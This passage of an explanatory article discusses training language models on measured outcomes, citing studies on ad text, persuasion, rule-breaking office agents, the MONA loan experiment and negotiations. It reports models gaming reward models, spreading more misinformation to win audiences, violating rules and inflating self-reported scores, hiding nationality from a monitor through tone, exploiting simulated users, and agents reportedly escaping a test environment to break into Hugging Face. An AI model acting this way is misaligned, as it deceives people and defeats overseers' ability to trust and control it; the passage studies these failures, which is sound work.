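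Clicks are noisy. Suppose two texts have true click rates of 3.1% and 3.3%, and each gets 2,000 views, the minimum in Meta's data. The better text would get more clicks only about 64% of the time. Raising that to 95% would take about 42,000 views per text.

Purchases matter more to an advertiser than clicks but are even rarer. If 2% of clicks led to a purchase, it would take more than two million views of each text to pick the better seller with the same reliability. Jiang and colleagues used clicks because purchases were too sparse, and they don't report whether people bought more.

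The reward model also had flaws that the ad-writing model could exploit. After enough training, the reward score kept rising while the advertisements became repetitive or irrelevant. The team used a second reward model and a small set of human preference labels to help choose an earlier version, so people still judged the text before it went live.

### Deception that wins an audience

Clicks and sales are results for the advertiser, but customers make these choices based on what they expect from a product they have not yet used. Training on those choices can therefore reward the same misleading replies as training on immediate ratings.

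*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this with product pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, wrote competing messages from the same source material and were told to stay truthful. GPT-4o-mini played 20 different people who chose between the messages, and each model was trained on the majority's choices. In the version shown below, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments, which could indicate what did and didn't work in a message.

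| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | False or misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The paper's headline figures are relative increases, which sound larger than the absolute changes. Qwen's rate of disinformation on social media rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, which the paper reports as a 188.6% increase. The abstract also pairs some gains with harms from a different model or training method.

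Qwen's social media result is the clearest. One of its posts raised the death toll in a bombing from the 78 in the source article to 80. The sales evidence is weak. The test set had 1,024 products, so if the models wrote one pitch for each, Qwen produced about four additional misleading pitches after training and Llama about three. Qwen's sales also hardly improved, so its extra false claims can't have helped much. Llama's social media posts became more accurate as they became more popular, so competition for an audience doesn't always favor deception.

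El and Zou tested one of the gains with human participants, who preferred the trained Llama's product description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This suggests that the simulated customers' preferences roughly matched people's. The participants said which description would make them more likely to buy, but they didn't buy anything or find out whether the description was true.

### Good results by forbidden means

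An accurate measure of results can still teach a model to break rules. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on simulated office tasks. The model could complete the tasks legitimately, but it could score higher by cheating. For example, it had to process a batch of jobs with a limited number of requests to an outside service. Exceeding the limit got more real work done, but the instructions prohibited it.

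Shen trained one version on the work completed and another with a penalty for any rule violation. A violation counts as "profitable" if it earned more than the best permitted strategy could.

| Measure | Before training | Rewarded for work | Rewarded for work, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable violations, small allowance | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Tasks completed within the rules, small allowance | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
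| Share of possible work done, large allowance | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

A developer who tested only the amount of work would see a better model in the middle column. In a software-repair task, the reward was less accurate because it came from the agent's reports. The reported scores approached the maximum while the actual repairs got worse.

Mixing in tasks that didn't reward violations delayed the model's violations but didn't prevent them. When 25% of the training tasks rewarded violations, the model committed profitable ones in 18.8% of restricted test runs at one stage of training, compared with 81.3% when all tasks rewarded them. After 128 updates, the rate with the 25% mixture had reached 97.9%.

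In theory, the penalty works if it exceeds the extra reward from cheating. If the best permitted strategy scores 0.70 and the best forbidden one 0.95, any penalty above 0.25 makes the permitted strategy score higher. In practice, penalties worked well when applied from the start of training but only partly removed shortcuts the model had already learned. They also require a program that can detect the violation. Shen built such programs into the tasks, but they would be harder to write for most workplaces, where some rules are unwritten.

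Released models differ greatly in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up shared storage and deleted a large file another team was using. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

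We can't tell from these rates how much of the cheating comes from outcome rewards, because the tracker compares finished models whose training differs in many ways. But the rates do show that a capable agent doesn't have to cheat often. Cheating can also have serious consequences. According to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

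### Approval without results

Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA, which rewards an agent based on an overseer's forecasts, to prevent some of these shortcuts. Their loan experiment shows why the forecasts must not depend on results. An agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected it using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time.

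The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning evaded the monitor by describing the same finances favorably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, then using the tone to decide. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, its accuracy fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and the swap didn't affect its score.

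The researchers then based the agent's approval on a result instead of the overseer's forecast. A fixed copy of the model made a decision on each rewritten application, and approval depended on whether that decision was correct. The agent went back to hiding nationality in the tone. Hindsight ratings could cause the same problem, because they also let later results influence the reward for an earlier step.

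Hindsight made the chatbots in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiments more honest, which seems to conflict with the loan agent example. But those chatbots misled customers directly, whereas the loan agent used one step to prepare another. Hindsight doesn't stop an agent from arranging a result that looks good, so Farquhar and colleagues would use forecasts for long tasks and look for other ways to catch individual bad steps.

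### Learning from results outside a simulator

Liu and colleagues trained their buyer using 512 negotiations for each of about 60 steps, or about 30,700 in total. If each negotiation took ten minutes, real sellers would have spent about 5,000 hours on them. Other results take longer, such as those of a drug trial, an example Silver and Sutton give. By the time the results arrive, the developer may have replaced the model that gave the advice.

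It's also hard to tell which move led to the result, since GRPO rewards even a clumsy insult if the seller happens to accept the next offer. Averaging over many attempts at the same situation reduces this problem. Piche and colleagues replayed each game with the same cards, so luck in the deal didn't affect the comparison. Without this step, the average score in Trust-and-Split fell from 41 to 27. Nobody can replay a real salary negotiation eight times under the same conditions, because the employer would remember the earlier attempts. Meta came close by showing different people different versions of the same advertisement, but that works only when an action is cheap and thousands of people see it.

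Trying things out on people can also hurt them. A weak advertisement loses a few clicks, but an assistant that learned to give medical or career advice by trial and error would need some users to follow bad advice. Its developer might not be able to predict how badly it would behave. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) trained 11 models on the satisfaction of simulated users, some of whom rewarded short-sighted advice. Larger models exploited those users less when playing a therapist (a rank correlation of −0.84 with size) but more when giving general advice about risky actions (0.81). Most existing safety tests didn't predict which models would exploit users.

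Simulation avoids the risk to people but brings back the problem of realism. The trained buyer's drop from 0.77 to about 0.4 came from replacing one language model with another. A person who feels insulted by a \$10 offer for a \$70 cologne might leave, and the study didn't test that.

### Ratings and results compared

| | Ratings of replies | Measured results |
|---|---|---|
| What a model can learn | Qualities that raters recognize, such as clarity and courtesy | Any strategy that raises the measure, including ones raters would overlook |
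| How a model can game them | Flattery, unearned confidence, concealed failures | Lies to the other party, broken rules, tampering with the measure |
| What they leave out | Consequences that raters don't foresee | Harm to people whose interests aren't in the score |
| Main cost | Raters' time and expertise | Many complete attempts, delays and risk to the people involved |
| Effect of an adaptive opponent | Old ratings can become wrong, and raters may not notice | Old results can become wrong, but new losses show up in the score |

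Ratings and results can also agree, as they did in Shani and colleagues' simulated car sales, where the judge could read the price in the conversation. Liu and colleagues' reward depends on both the price and the seller's private cost, which a rater reading the messages wouldn't know. A rater who knew that cost could make much the same comparison, and could also mark down a buyer who lied to get the price.
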